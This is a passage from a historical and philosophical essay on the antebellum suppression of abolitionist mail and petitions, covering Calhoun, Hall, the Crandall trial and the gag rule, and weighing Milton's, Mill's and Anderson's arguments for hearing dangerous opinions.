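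Calhoun understood that the power to censor may pass to people with different opinions, but he applied this to Congress and not to South Carolina. In his report, he wrote that the states had an "incontrovertible" right to ban any publication likely to disturb the relation between master and slave. A sermon that gently persuaded a planter to free the people he enslaved would disturb that relation as surely as a call to arms. Calhoun's bill was just as broad, and it dropped President Jackson's condition that the sender must intend a revolt. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex Parte Jackson* (1878), the bill covered any printed, written or pictorial matter "touching the subject of slavery" that the receiving state had prohibited.

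Hiland Hall, a congressman from Vermont, wrote a minority report against both plans. Like Calhoun, he cited James Madison's attack on the Sedition Act and held that a right to print is worth little without a right to circulate. Hall added that because the federal government had a monopoly on regular mail, a power to refuse papers for their opinions could destroy the press.

Under a federal ban, he argued, postmasters would need a censor near every printing press to certify each issue of each periodical. Otherwise any of many thousands of postmasters could condemn a paper in secret. A publisher accused of a crime would normally get a jury, but here an official would seize and destroy his property, perhaps without his ever learning of it. Officials could gather their evidence only by prying into the mail, and nobody would trust the mail after that.

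Calhoun's plan had a different flaw, which Hall showed by imagining it used against other views. If Georgia could call on the federal government to enforce its ban on antislavery papers, every other state could do the same with whatever it disliked. One state might exclude Catholic doctrine and another Protestant doctrine. A Georgian could be tried in federal court for mailing something to Massachusetts that Massachusetts had banned.

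Hall conceded that Congress could keep forged banknotes out of the mail. Anyone who accepts a forged note is cheated, whatever he believes about slavery, so banning forgeries does not require judging an opinion.

### Who was supposed to read the pamphlets

The society had addressed its envelopes to white ministers, merchants and politicians. Very few enslaved people could read, and none had a box at Huger's post office. But Kendall complained of pictures designed to work on "the passions of the colored men", and Jackson complained of appeals "addressed to the passions of the slaves".

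This does not fully refute the claim. Enslaved people in a planter's house could get hold of his pamphlets, and those who could not read could listen to someone else read or look at the pictures. That summer an enslaved young man in Washington entered his owner's bedroom at night with an axe, though he did not harm her. The *National Intelligencer* blamed the attack on antislavery publications because the threats he shouted sounded like them, and the Carolinian reprinted the story. Anyone who already believed that the pamphlets caused violence would have found this convincing. But the resemblance is weak evidence, since an enslaved man could be angry about slavery and say so without having encountered the pamphlets.

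A court considered the claim in April 1836, when Reuben Crandall stood trial in Washington for publishing seditious libels. The prosecutor was Francis Scott Key, who had written "The Star-Spangled Banner". Crandall, a Northern doctor, had come to Georgetown and was collecting plants. Constables had searched his office the previous August and found about 150 antislavery pamphlets. When one constable announced this to a crowd in a shop, somebody proposed hanging Crandall from a tree.

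*The Trial of Reuben Crandall, M.D.* (1836), by an anonymous lawyer, gives the arguments at length. The prosecution could clearly prove only one act of publication, Crandall's reluctant loan of a pamphlet to a white man named Henry King. King had noticed the pamphlet in Crandall's office, remarked that "the latitude is too far south for these things", and asked to borrow it. Richard Coxe, for the defence, argued that lending a pamphlet to a sensible white man could not show an intent to rouse slaves. If it did, Coxe said, the prosecutor, Key, was guiltier than Crandall, because Key had been reading the worst passages aloud to everyone in court.

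Coxe also read out passages on slavery by Thomas Jefferson, Patrick Henry and other Southerners, including Key himself, who supported sending free Black people to Africa. Coxe said the only difference in language was that the pamphlets were somewhat milder. Key answered that those men wanted white people to end slavery gradually, while the abolitionists wanted it to end at once. If that was the difference, the pamphlets were criminal because of their conclusion.

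Key had better arguments than that. One pamphlet warned that the slave would some day discover his strength, and that "his torch will be at the threshold" of the planter. The author meant this as a reason for slaveholders to free people soon, but an enslaved listener might have heard encouragement. Key also said the pictures of white men whipping Black children could only be meant for people who could not read. Perhaps some were, but enslaved people already knew about whipping, and a New York clerk or a Charleston minister who had avoided looking would have learned more from the pictures.

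The jury acquitted Crandall after a short deliberation, but he had already spent eight months in jail. His case supports Hall's point about procedure, since twelve men who heard both sides, in a city where slavery was legal, rejected a charge that a postmaster could have upheld alone and in private. But it was only one jury, and the District of Columbia had no statute on incendiary papers of the kind that existed further south.

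A second mailing, in 1849, was a stronger test of the claim. *Ablaze* (2022), an essay in the journal Southern Spaces, tells the story of William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina minister who had inherited slaves. He read abolitionist pamphlets in the 1830s, found that he could not fully answer them, and eventually freed most of the people he held. He later wrote the tracts in this mailing for white South Carolinians who owned no slaves, arguing that rich planters monopolised political office and kept other white men poor. The tracts mostly left out the cruelty of slavery and did not call for immediate abolition, let alone revolt.

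Several Southern newspapers still said the pamphlets were likely to cause slave uprisings. In Pendleton, South Carolina, a crowd read extracts aloud on the village green, pushed past the postmaster and burned 38 pamphlets. Officials in Spartanburg jailed John Barrett, a young man who had been gathering addresses for Brisbane, and he died a few months after his release. Officials also arrested the Spartanburg postmaster, who had refused to let unauthorised people inspect the mail.

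The historian Stephen West, whom *Ablaze* cites, thinks that slaveholders in that part of the state were trying to police the opinions of the white majority who held no slaves. If they had feared only revolt, they might have worried less about a pamphlet on white men's share of political office. The crowd's behaviour also fits badly with the official fear of revolt. They read the pamphlets aloud and burned them on the green, a short walk from where enslaved people lived and worked, which was likely to show those people that slavery had enemies.

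White people in Charleston remembered Turner, and many of them probably did fear another revolt. But slavery itself was the source of the danger. An argument that persuaded owners to free people would have removed the motive for a revolt, and the bans kept out that argument along with Walker's. The bans also did little for white readers who disliked the pamphlets, since those readers could burn them themselves. They changed the reading only of people who might have wanted to continue.

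### A law that nobody enforced

The Senate voted Calhoun's bill down, with Henry Clay and Daniel Webster among its opponents. Congress then passed a general Post Office Act, which Jackson signed on 2 July 1836, a few weeks after the House adopted its "gag rule" against considering antislavery petitions. Section 32 of the act looked like a victory for Hall, because it set a fine of up to $500 for any postmaster who unlawfully detained a letter, pamphlet or newspaper, or gave one preference over another.

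The act's weak point was that it did not define "unlawfully". If South Carolina's laws made it a crime to hand over an antislavery newspaper, a postmaster could say that he was detaining it lawfully. Gillman and colleagues note that many later postmasters general read the act as forbidding delivery wherever a state had banned such papers. Calhoun therefore got most of what he wanted, although he had lost the vote. According to *assorting mail*, a 2009 post on elektratig's history blog, the historian Lacy Ford found that the government never enforced the act in the South, and that postmasters there went on using the discretion Kendall had given them. Most white Southerners were satisfied with this, though Ford agrees with Calhoun that it left them exposed, since another postmaster general could withdraw that discretion.

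According to Kaufmann (2026), in *Refusal to Deliver "Incendiary" Abolitionist Mail Leads to Killing*, Virginia law required postmasters to keep inflammatory publications from circulating, let a justice of the peace burn them in public, and made knowingly subscribing to them punishable by jail. Because the law punished people who had chosen to subscribe, it is hard to describe it as protection from unwanted mail.

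The federal government gave its formal opinion only in 1857. The postmaster at Yazoo, Mississippi, had refused to handle the *Cincinnati Gazette*, and the postmaster general asked Caleb Cushing, the attorney general, whether the refusal was legal. In his answer of 2 March, which Kellogg quotes at length, Cushing settled the meaning of "unlawfully" by reasoning that "it cannot be unlawful to detain that which it is unlawful to deliver". He added that even if Congress had expressly ordered postmasters to circulate papers that tended to incite insurrection, he would have treated the order as void, because the Constitution obliged the government to suppress insurrections.

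In support, Cushing argued that no one would expect a village postmaster to deliver handbills from a European government urging Americans to revolt. He thought the people of Mississippi deserved the same security against the people of Ohio. His opinion covered only unsealed printed matter whose character was notorious or open to view, so it did not allow postmasters to open private letters. He dismissed the complaint that it made them censors as "words of rhetorical exaggeration".

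The comparison works for a handbill that reads "rise tonight", but it gives a postmaster no way to distinguish that handbill from a newspaper with an antislavery editorial. Cushing wrote as though the difference were obvious, and he left the decision to officials whose neighbours would be very angry if they delivered incendiary material but would not notice if they withheld a harmless newspaper.

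Postmasters used their discretion freely after John Brown, a white abolitionist, tried to start a slave revolt at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, in October 1859. On 2 December, the day Virginia hanged Brown, Robert Glass, the postmaster of Lynchburg, wrote to Horace Greeley, the editor of the *New-York Tribune*. Glass said he would no longer deliver the *Tribune* because it was incendiary, and told Greeley to stop sending it. Greeley replied that his subscribers in Lynchburg had paid for their papers and that he would go on mailing them. If Glass or his masters chose to steal them, he wrote, "that is your affair". On 5 December the postmaster general, Joseph Holt, told another Virginia postmaster that no part of the government could lawfully help to incite insurrection "even in the remotest degree", a standard that almost any criticism of slavery could fail.

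The *Tribune* fiercely opposed slavery, but a Delaware postmaster reportedly refused to distribute even a local paper that wanted only the gradual, legal end of slavery in its own state. A Chicago newspaper reported the refusal in January 1860, according to House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College. Postmasters also withheld some copies of a book against slavery by Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian.

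Glass also owned one of Lynchburg's two newspapers. The Button family, who ran the other, accused him of using the post office to delay their deliveries. On 23 June 1860, while Glass was out of town, the quarrel ended in a street gunfight between his business partner's family and the Buttons, and Joseph Button died. Kaufmann does not establish whether Glass had held up the Buttons' papers. His neighbours could not easily find out either, because he sorted the mail in private, as Hall had said postmasters would.

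Glass resigned on 4 March 1861, the day Abraham Lincoln became president. By August the Union was at war with the seceding states, and Lincoln's postmaster general, Montgomery Blair, began to exclude Northern newspapers that sympathised with them. He stopped twelve publications in all. When Congress asked what authority he had, he cited the precedents of Kendall, Cushing and Holt, although he thought they had gone too far. He would not let 28,000 postmasters each decide what was lawful, and he objected that in peacetime the department had excluded discussions merely because they were "obnoxious to some special interest". He had also begun to keep obscene matter out of the mail on similar grounds. Calhoun had warned that a federal power over the mail might one day serve slavery's enemies, and under Blair it did, although Congress had never voted to create that power.

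## What the Southern ban did to the argument over slavery

In the 1820s most of the antislavery societies in the United States were in slave states. Within about ten years nearly all of those had disappeared, and Southern politicians who used to apologise for slavery were praising it. The ban on abolitionist mail came in the middle of this change and doesn't explain all of it. Much of the change began before the summer of 1835, and planters who were growing rich on cotton had their own reasons to stop listening to arguments against slavery.

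### White Southern debate before the ban

Benjamin Lundy, a Quaker who edited an antislavery newspaper in Baltimore, put the number of antislavery societies at about 130 in 1827. According to Shmoop's study guide *Abolitionists Trivia*, those in slave states outnumbered those in free states by at least four to one. Lundy's lists were incomplete, and most of the societies were small. Tennessee's reported about 600 members in 1823, and North Carolina's, which had the most, about 2,000 in 1826. Most members wanted slavery to end gradually, and many wanted freed people to move to Africa. Still, they could say in public that slavery was wrong. In 1828 an antislavery convention met for three days in the town hall at Winchester, Virginia, and nobody tried to stop it. Two years later North Carolina's Manumission Society published an address that called the slave system "radically evil".

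Other parts of the South were much less tolerant. No abolition societies formed in Georgia or South Carolina when they first spread through the Upper South in the 1790s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Abolition Societies*. In 1825 a South Carolinian cancelled his subscription to Lundy's paper because he did not dare receive it. In 1827 magistrates in Smithfield, Virginia, broke up a meeting to found an abolition society, saying that no law authorised one. So white Southerners were already under pressure to keep quiet before Walker's *Appeal* or Turner's revolt.

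After Turner's revolt, white Virginians discussed slavery more openly than they had for decades. In an editorial reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Proscription of the Press!*, the editors of the *Richmond Enquirer* wrote that they had avoided the subject for 27 years until the revolt raised "the floodgates of discussion". Hundreds of people petitioned the legislature to end slavery, according to Bunk's *The Birthplace of American Slavery Debated Abolishing it*. The Grateful American Foundation notes that several petitions asked instead for the removal of free Black people.

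Proslavery delegates tried to keep emancipation off the agenda, but the House of Delegates voted 93 to 27 to send a Quaker petition to a committee. On 11 January 1832, delegate William Goode tried to prevent discussion by moving to take the subject away from the committee. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the president, responded with a plan for gradual emancipation. According to the Nat Turner Project, the House then voted 116 to 7 to debate both proposals, and Goode's motion led to two weeks of debate.

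Some delegates still thought the House should not discuss slavery at all. One refused to debate what he called the "abstract" question of its morality, according to History News Network's *Another Thomas Jefferson Tried to Eliminate Slavery in Virginia*. The committee's chairman, William Brodnax, strongly disagreed with them, although he thought his committee was unlikely to back a plan like Randolph's.

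On 25 January the House refused, by 71 to 60, to postpone the matter indefinitely. It then voted 73 to 58 against a resolution declaring it expedient to pass laws abolishing slavery (Nat Turner Project, *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*). If eight delegates had changed sides, the resolution would have passed, but it would have committed Virginia only to the opinion that some law was desirable. Everyone who spoke in the debate was white, and Randolph wanted the people he freed to leave the country.

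### What changed, and how much of it the ban caused

Thomas Dew, a professor in Virginia, published a review of the debate later in 1832. He argued that people had exaggerated the evils of slavery, set out what he saw as its benefits, and predicted that gradual emancipation would fail. *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997), a Virginia Tech thesis, finds that the case for slavery was already changing radically during the debate. So the idea that slavery was a positive good took shape about three years before the Charleston mob burned the mail. It took shape among people who had just heard the case for emancipation at length, and hearing an argument can lead people to build a better defence against it.

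By 1835 South Carolina's governor, George McDuffie, was calling slavery the "cornerstone" of the state's republican government. Calhoun told the Senate that slavery benefited the whole nation and that nearly a billion dollars was at stake. He was right that a great deal of money depended on it. American cotton output rose from about 150,000 bales in 1814 to 4 million in 1860, according to Shmoop's *Abolitionists Statistics*, and the enslaved population nearly doubled between 1830 and 1860, to almost 4 million. Planters with that much to lose had a strong motive to believe Dew, whether or not their mail was censored.

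The ban does more to explain why the subject stayed closed. In 1832 the Virginia committee had called a law against slavery inexpedient only "for the present", and people who lose a vote like that usually try again. But under Virginia's 1849 code, a man who repeated the boldest speeches of 1832 might have gone to jail. A South Carolina newspaper, the *Columbia Telescope*, declared that slavery "is not and shall not be open for discussion", and threatened to cut out the tongue of anyone who lectured its readers about it.

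White Southerners who turned against slavery despite the ban tended to leave. James Birney, the son of a prominent Kentucky slaveholder, freed the people he inherited and published an antislavery weekly in the South. He moved to Cincinnati in 1836 after facing mob violence, as Gillman and colleagues recount. William Brisbane, whose pamphlets the crowd at Pendleton burned in 1849, had once edited a Baptist paper that attacked abolitionists. After he turned against slavery, he was arrested twice and threatened by a mob, so he moved to Cincinnati too, according to Furman University.

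Sarah and Angelina Grimké, the daughters of a slaveholding judge in Charleston, had moved north in the 1820s, before the ban, but it stopped them from reaching Southern readers. When Angelina published her *Appeal to the Christian Women of the South* in 1836, Southern postmasters destroyed copies, and the mayor of Charleston warned her mother that the police would arrest Angelina if she visited. The South was losing the people best able to argue with slaveholders, because they had grown up with slavery and nobody could plausibly say they did not know what it was like.

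Southern censors did not cause every break between slavery's defenders and its opponents. In 1845 Southern Baptists formed their own convention after the national missionary society refused to appoint a known slaveholder, according to Wake Forest University's *Defending the Indefensible*. In that case the opponents of slaveholding had refused to go on as before, and they had good reason to.

The ban probably made the most difference to white Southerners who owned no slaves. Hinton Helper addressed them directly in *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857), which compared the agriculture, wealth and spending of the free and slave states. He argued that slavery had kept the South poor and called immediate abolition the South's "true policy". Helper had little sympathy for enslaved people and wanted them to leave the country once they were free, so nobody could easily mistake his economic argument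 for a call to revolt. Southern authorities still suppressed the book. In 1860 North Carolina courts convicted Daniel Worth, an elderly minister, of circulating it and sentenced him to a year in prison.

Most white Southerners owned no slaves, and they could have outvoted the planters. The officials who jailed a minister over Helper's book evidently thought it might persuade them. Perhaps it would not have, since many hoped to own slaves one day or feared what free Black people might do.

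### Petitions, mobs and the liberties of white people

Northerners could read what they liked about slavery, but in the 1830s many wanted abolitionists silenced too. Shmoop counts 165 incidents of mob violence against abolitionists in Northern cities between 1833 and 1838.

Cincinnati merchants feared that Birney's new paper, *The Philanthropist*, would drive away their Southern customers. Birney had offered slaveholders space in it to defend slavery. In July 1836 a public meeting recognised the liberty of the press "in its utmost extent", and then resolved that only the paper's closure could prevent violence. A week later a crowd wrecked the presses. On 7 November 1837 a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed the antislavery editor Elijah Lovejoy as he defended a new press. Mobs had destroyed his earlier ones. In 1838 people threw rocks through the windows while Angelina Grimké addressed an antislavery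 convention in Philadelphia, and a mob later burned the building down, according to *Organizing against Slavery*.

Southern legislatures wanted abolitionism suppressed by law as well as by mobs. According to Providence College's *The Gag Rule and the Politics of Slavery*, South Carolina, Georgia, Virginia and Alabama demanded that Northern states censor antislavery publications and meetings. Maine replied that its citizens had no business interfering with slavery elsewhere. In Rhode Island, the legislator Benjamin Hazard proposed a law against acts designed to incite slaves. The assembly shelved his bill, but Hazard canceled a hearing where abolitionists were going to testify.

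Abolitionists had been petitioning Congress to end slavery in the District of Columbia, which Congress governed directly. On 26 May 1836 the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 to lay aside every petition "relating in any way" to slavery without printing it, referring it to a committee or taking any other action. The day before, John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented a Massachusetts district, tried to speak against the resolutions. When Southern members blocked him, he asked, "Am I gagged or not?" The resolution became known as the gag rule. Henry Pinckney of South Carolina, who proposed it, warned that debating the petitions could overthrow "the whole system of civil society" in the slave states.

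The gag rule applied to petitions for or against slavery, but it mainly affected slavery's opponents, because few people petition Congress to leave things as they are. In February 1837 Adams asked the Speaker whether the rule covered a petition that seemed to come from enslaved people. Furious Southern members demanded that the House punish him. He revealed only afterward that the petitioners were asking Congress not to abolish slavery. The House still went on to resolve that slaves had no right to petition, so many members evidently cared less about what the petition said than about who had sent it.

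Adams fought the rule every year, objecting that it violated the Constitution and the rights of his constituents. He was not fighting for abolition, at least at first, and he told the House that he did not support ending slavery in Washington. In December 1835 he had predicted that members who suppressed petitions would next have to suppress speech in the House, then the press, and finally religion, since many people opposed slavery on religious grounds. The House made the gag a standing rule in 1840 and repealed it on 3 December 1844, after Northern Democrats began to withdraw their support. The Senate had its own way of setting antislavery petitions aside, which lasted into the 1850s.

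Abolitionists kept sending petitions. Providence College puts the number at more than 300,000 by 1837, although its subtotals add up to about 410,000 and may count signatures rather than petitions. It cites the historian Manisha Sinha, who estimates that abolitionists eventually sent Congress and the state legislatures more than 600,000 petitions with nearly two million signatures.

The number of societies also grew, from 4 in 1833 to 47 in 1834 and about 1,300 in 1838, by Shmoop's count. The American Anti-Slavery Society claimed 250,000 members that year in 1,350 local branches, according to EBSCO. That membership figure looks too high. The Liberator Files' *1006 Anti-Slavery Societies nationally* reproduces the society's previous count, in which the branches that reported their membership averaged about 92 people. At that rate, 1,350 branches would have had about 124,000 members. Censorship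 also cannot explain all the growth, because the number of societies had increased more than tenfold before any mailbags were burned.

Censorship gave abolitionists a new argument. Birney wrote in September 1835 that the struggle was no longer only about freeing Black people, and that "freedom for the white" was now at stake. His colleagues in Ohio told the citizens of Cincinnati that either Southern slavery or Northern liberty would have to end. A Massachusetts farmer who had never thought much about slavery could see that Congress was refusing to read his neighbour's petition, and he might join the campaign without coming to care about enslaved people. Many Northerners opposed slaveholders' power while thinking Black people inferior. Censorship made slavery less popular in the North, but some of slavery's new opponents had learned only that it threatened their own freedom.

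### Anderson's account of moral learning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used the history of abolition to work out how societies correct moral mistakes. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how people can tell whether a change in norms is progress without assuming that their own view is right. She answers that they should examine how the change came about. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Such processes include reducing bias and what she calls experiments in living, in which people try a new arrangement and find out whether everyone affected can accept it.

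Anderson thinks power over others is a major source of bias, because people who can enforce what they want find it hard to distinguish that from what is right. One of her examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he thought enslaved people should wait decades for their freedom. He imagined that they would take revenge and wreck the economy if freed at once.

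Anderson thinks argument alone did not correct this sort of bias. Slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule but disputed how it applied to slaves. They also wrote at length that enslaved people were happier than Northern workers. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to ask for owners. By escaping, enslaved people both freed themselves and provided evidence against the slaveholders' claim.

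She concludes that the powerful need to hear from the people they oppress, and that those people need to organise and resist so that nobody can ignore them. She points out that twentieth-century segregationists were happy to talk indefinitely but gave way only when boycotts and marches disrupted ordinary life.

Suppose a woman escapes from a Georgia plantation in 1845 and publishes her story in Boston. Her owner has been telling his neighbours that his slaves are content. The neighbours know she has gone, but the ban keeps her book out of Georgia, so they hear only his explanation, perhaps that a Northern agitator tricked her, and not the testimony that would help them understand why she left. Southern laws also kept enslaved people from learning to read, and the gag rule kept the House from hearing petitions that others sent on their behalf.

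Censoring the mail could not hide Turner's revolt from Virginians, and the revolt did start a debate. But Black Americans had no part in the public conversation about slavery until events such as revolts pushed them into the newspapers, according to The Panorama's *The Press and Slavery in America* (2017). White editors and officials then explained those events to white readers. Unsurprisingly, many Virginians who wanted to end slavery in 1832 were thinking mainly of their own safety.

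Anderson draws large conclusions from a few cases, most of them about slavery and race. Her account also seems to leave little hope for victims who cannot organise. Animals cannot organise, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to them, so people can sometimes notice a wrong without resistance from its victims. If they could not, the pigs in the farming community would have no hope. In an earlier lecture, *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) makes the more modest claim that people are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can take part. That seems right, and the laws on animals do not count against it.

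Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, objects that one of Anderson's main examples, the British campaign against the slave trade, does not fit Anderson's account. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, but they were a small minority, and most who signed petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Tam also thinks the British public knew slavery was wrong long before the campaign began. Defenders of the trade in Britain mostly avoided moral questions and talked about the economy. In her view, Britons went along with the trade because they expected one another to, and abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that it dishonoured the nation.

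Tam may be right about Britain, but Anderson's account fits the American South better, since slaveholders there produced many moral arguments for slavery. Censorship could do just as much harm if Tam is right, because people who privately disapprove of something need to discover that their neighbours disapprove too, and they do so through petitions, boycotts and public meetings. A white farmer in South Carolina who had doubts about slavery in 1850 had no safe way to find out how many others shared them.

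### Britain and the people who had to be persuaded

Abolitionist pamphlets converted very few slaveholders. Brisbane and Birney are famous partly because they were unusual. This evidence is hard to interpret because the ban kept most of the pamphlets from reaching their intended readers. But the societies of the 1820s, which argued much more gently, had not persuaded any Southern legislature to end slavery.

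Slaveholders in the British colonies were no easier to persuade, but British campaigners did not need their agreement because Parliament could overrule them. The Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade began work in 1787, and within a few years pamphlets, poems and sermons against the trade circulated widely in Britain (HistPhil, 2023). A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 and passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

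Enslaved people in Jamaica rose in December 1831, four months after Turner's revolt in Virginia. Virginia's legislators debated ending slavery for two weeks and put the question aside. In Britain, missionaries returning from Jamaica told large audiences what they had seen, and Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery less than two years after the rising. But most of the members of Parliament who voted for it owned no slaves, and they gave the owners £20 million in compensation. Virginia's legislators would have been voting on their own property and their neighbours', so open debate cannot explain the whole difference.

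Freedom to argue did not make British abolition inevitable either. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution created. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that people questioned slavery in many societies, but a lasting movement against it arose only once. If he is right, a censor who silenced a few dozen people in the 1780s might have delayed abolition for a very long time.

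It took a war to end slavery in the United States, but argument also helped end it. Years of petitions, newspapers and lectures had helped build a Northern majority that would not let slavery spread. When that majority elected Lincoln in 1860, most of the slave states seceded, and enslaved people who escaped to Union lines and joined the army helped defeat them.

In both countries, abolition depended heavily on arguments reaching people who had power over slaveholders and less to lose from ending slavery. In Britain those people were voters and members of Parliament, and in the United States they were mostly Northerners. The South also had many white voters who owned no slaves, but the ban kept the case against slavery from most of them for 26 years. Nobody knows how they would have voted if they had heard it.

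## The philosophical case for hearing dangerous arguments, and its critics

White Southerners who supported the ban on abolitionist mail thought it kept out something false and dangerous. Telling them the pamphlets were true would only have restarted the quarrel. They needed a reason to hear an argument they were convinced was wrong. The poet John Milton and the philosopher John Stuart Mill both tried to give such a reason, and their critics found real faults in their reasoning.

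### Milton on licensers and untested virtue

In 1643, after a short period of uncensored printing, England's Parliament again required authors to get a licence before publishing. According to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities kept Milton from getting a licence that year for an essay defending divorce. He responded in 1644 with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet written as a speech to Parliament, which he published without a licence. He told his Protestant readers that they had copied licensing from the Inquisition and the Council of Trent. He also wrote that he had met Galileo in Italy, by then an old man and a prisoner of the Inquisition.

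Milton argued in *Areopagitica* that licensing would fall to the wrong people. Anyone who decides which books may be published ought to be unusually learned and careful, but such a person would hate to spend his days reading bad manuscripts, so the work would go to the ignorant, the lazy and the greedy. Milton added that nobody could trust the licensers unless they had "the grace of infallibility and uncorruptedness". If bad books corrupt their readers, they should also corrupt the licensers, who read them first.

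The history of the Southern mail supports him, since village postmasters were not chosen for their skill in judging political arguments. A government could partly meet the objection by hiring better censors, but the Congregation of the Index had some learned members and still misjudged Copernicus.

Milton also thought that shielding people makes them weaker. He could not praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue", because people who have never faced temptation have not shown that they can resist it. "That which purifies us is trial," he wrote, "and trial is by what is contrary." He argued that removing the occasion for a sin does not remove the sin, since a greedy man who loses all his treasure is still greedy. He applied this to belief as well, calling a man who believes something only because his pastor says so "a heretic in the truth", even if the pastor is right.

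Milton's claim that trial strengthens people holds only for those who come through it. A recovering gambler who walks past a casino every evening may grow steadier or may start gambling again, and Milton gives no way to tell which will happen. His argument works better for judgment than for temptation, because people can't learn to recognise bad arguments without meeting some, just as medical students can't learn to recognise measles from descriptions of healthy skin. This is a reason to let people meet dangerous arguments at a rate they can handle, but not to let in everything.

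Milton did not want to tolerate everything. He asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" But in the same pamphlet he accepted that the state should watch books closely and punish harmful ones after publication, as the extracts in First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks* show. He also said Catholicism should be "extirpate", or rooted out, because he thought it destroyed other religions and civil governments, as LitCharts notes. That might justify stopping a church from seizing power, but it is a poor reason to stop anyone from reading its arguments. Cambridge University Library's *To Know, to Utter, and to Argue Freely* warns against treating him as a prototype liberal.

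### Mill's argument, step by step

Mill did not share Milton's confidence that truth wins. In *On Liberty* (1859), he listed the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought a true opinion's only real advantage is that somebody will probably rediscover it, perhaps centuries later.

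The second chapter of the book contains his case for free discussion. Finocchiaro, in *Mill's On Liberty and Argumentation Theory*, reconstructs it as three smaller arguments, which fit together roughly like this:

1. An opinion that the authorities suppress is true, partly true or false.
2. If it is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. The authorities can't rule this out, because they are fallible.
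3. If it is partly true, people lose whatever truth the accepted opinion leaves out, and accepted opinions are seldom the whole truth.
4. If it is false, people who never hear it forget the grounds for the true opinion, and in time they forget what the true opinion means.
5. So suppressing an opinion costs people something in every case.

In *On Liberty*, Mill used the example of Marcus Aurelius, a learned, just and gentle Roman emperor who authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would make society fall apart. Mill advised any Christian who felt sure enough to punish atheism to ask whether he was wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

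Mill's example for the third step was Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who praised the simple life at a time when educated people admired everything modern. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth than his opponents. But Rousseau had noticed that artificial societies can demoralise people, which his opponents had missed.

For the fourth step, Mill pointed to the Christians of his own day, who agreed that the poor are blessed but never thought of giving their money away. The early Christians, who had to defend their faith against hostile neighbours, had taken its teachings more seriously. More generally, Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He added that people have to hear the other side from someone who believes it and will defend it in earnest, not just from their own teachers. This is close to Anderson's point about hearing from the oppressed themselves.

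This part of the argument supports good teaching more than it supports an open post. Mill admitted that people will dispute fewer questions as knowledge grows, and he wanted teachers to find substitutes for real opponents, such as Socratic questioning. A shielded community could hold debates every winter with its best speaker arguing against the farms, but the speaker could only use objections that someone in the community had already thought of.

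The conclusion in step 5 is also weaker than the one Mill wanted, which was that authorities should never suppress an opinion for being wrong or harmful. To reach that, he also needed to show that the loss from suppression always outweighs the harm it prevents. Many people defended certain beliefs as useful to society, whether or not they were true. Mill replied that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs free discussion as much as its truth does. He was right, but a disputed harm may still be real. His argument shows that suppression always involves some loss, but not that the loss is always greater than the harm prevented.

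Mill did allow punishment for some speech. His example, at the start of his third chapter, is the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. He thought a newspaper should be free to print it, but that the authorities may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A speaker who told the same mob that corn dealers were blameless would go free, so the exception does not treat both conclusions alike. But it doesn't keep the opinion from anyone, because the mob can still read it in the newspaper. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares this to Mill's policy on trade, which was generally to leave it alone but to interfere where the damage to others is severe.

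Mill set an even stricter condition in a footnote on killing tyrants. The state could punish someone for urging a particular killing only if an attempt followed and was probably connected to the urging. Virginia's governor could not have met that condition when he blamed Turner's revolt on Walker's pamphlet, since nobody showed that Turner had read it.

The exception in Mill's first chapter is much broader. He wrote that his principle did not apply to children or to "backward states of society", whose members he thought could not yet improve through free and equal discussion. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern such people if it aimed at their improvement. Any guardian can claim that his wards are not ready yet. Slaveholders often made this claim about enslaved people, and they passed laws against teaching them to read, which helped keep the claim looking true.

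### Does a censor claim to be infallible?

Mill wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," and he raised the obvious objection himself. Governments levy taxes and fight wars based on beliefs that may be wrong, yet nobody accuses them of claiming to be infallible, because they are using their best judgment. On this view, a government that bans a harmful book isn't claiming infallibility either.

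Mill answered that presuming a belief is true because nobody has refuted it, when everyone has had the chance, is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. He argued that we are entitled to act on a belief only if people are free to contradict it. Even Newton's physics, he thought, would deserve less confidence if the law forbade people to question it.

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer whose father and grandfather had both worked against slavery, published his reply, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, as a series of newspaper articles and then as a book in March 1873. Stephen argued that we can be rationally sure of many things whether or not other people are free to deny them. A law against denying that London Bridge exists would be silly, but it would not weaken the evidence for the bridge, and the legislators who passed it would not be claiming that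 they could never be wrong. He also noted that a government may suppress a statement without calling it false. It may think the statement is true but harmful to discuss, as with gossip about someone's private life.

Stephen wanted to judge restrictions case by case, by their advantages and disadvantages. He compared liberty to a hole in a water pipe. The right size for the hole depends on the water, the pipe and what the water is for.

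Stephen is right that a censor doesn't have to claim to be infallible. The censors at the Index could have said, "We may be mistaken about Luther, but souls are at stake and we have to act on our best judgment." That position is coherent, and Mill's slogan doesn't refute it.

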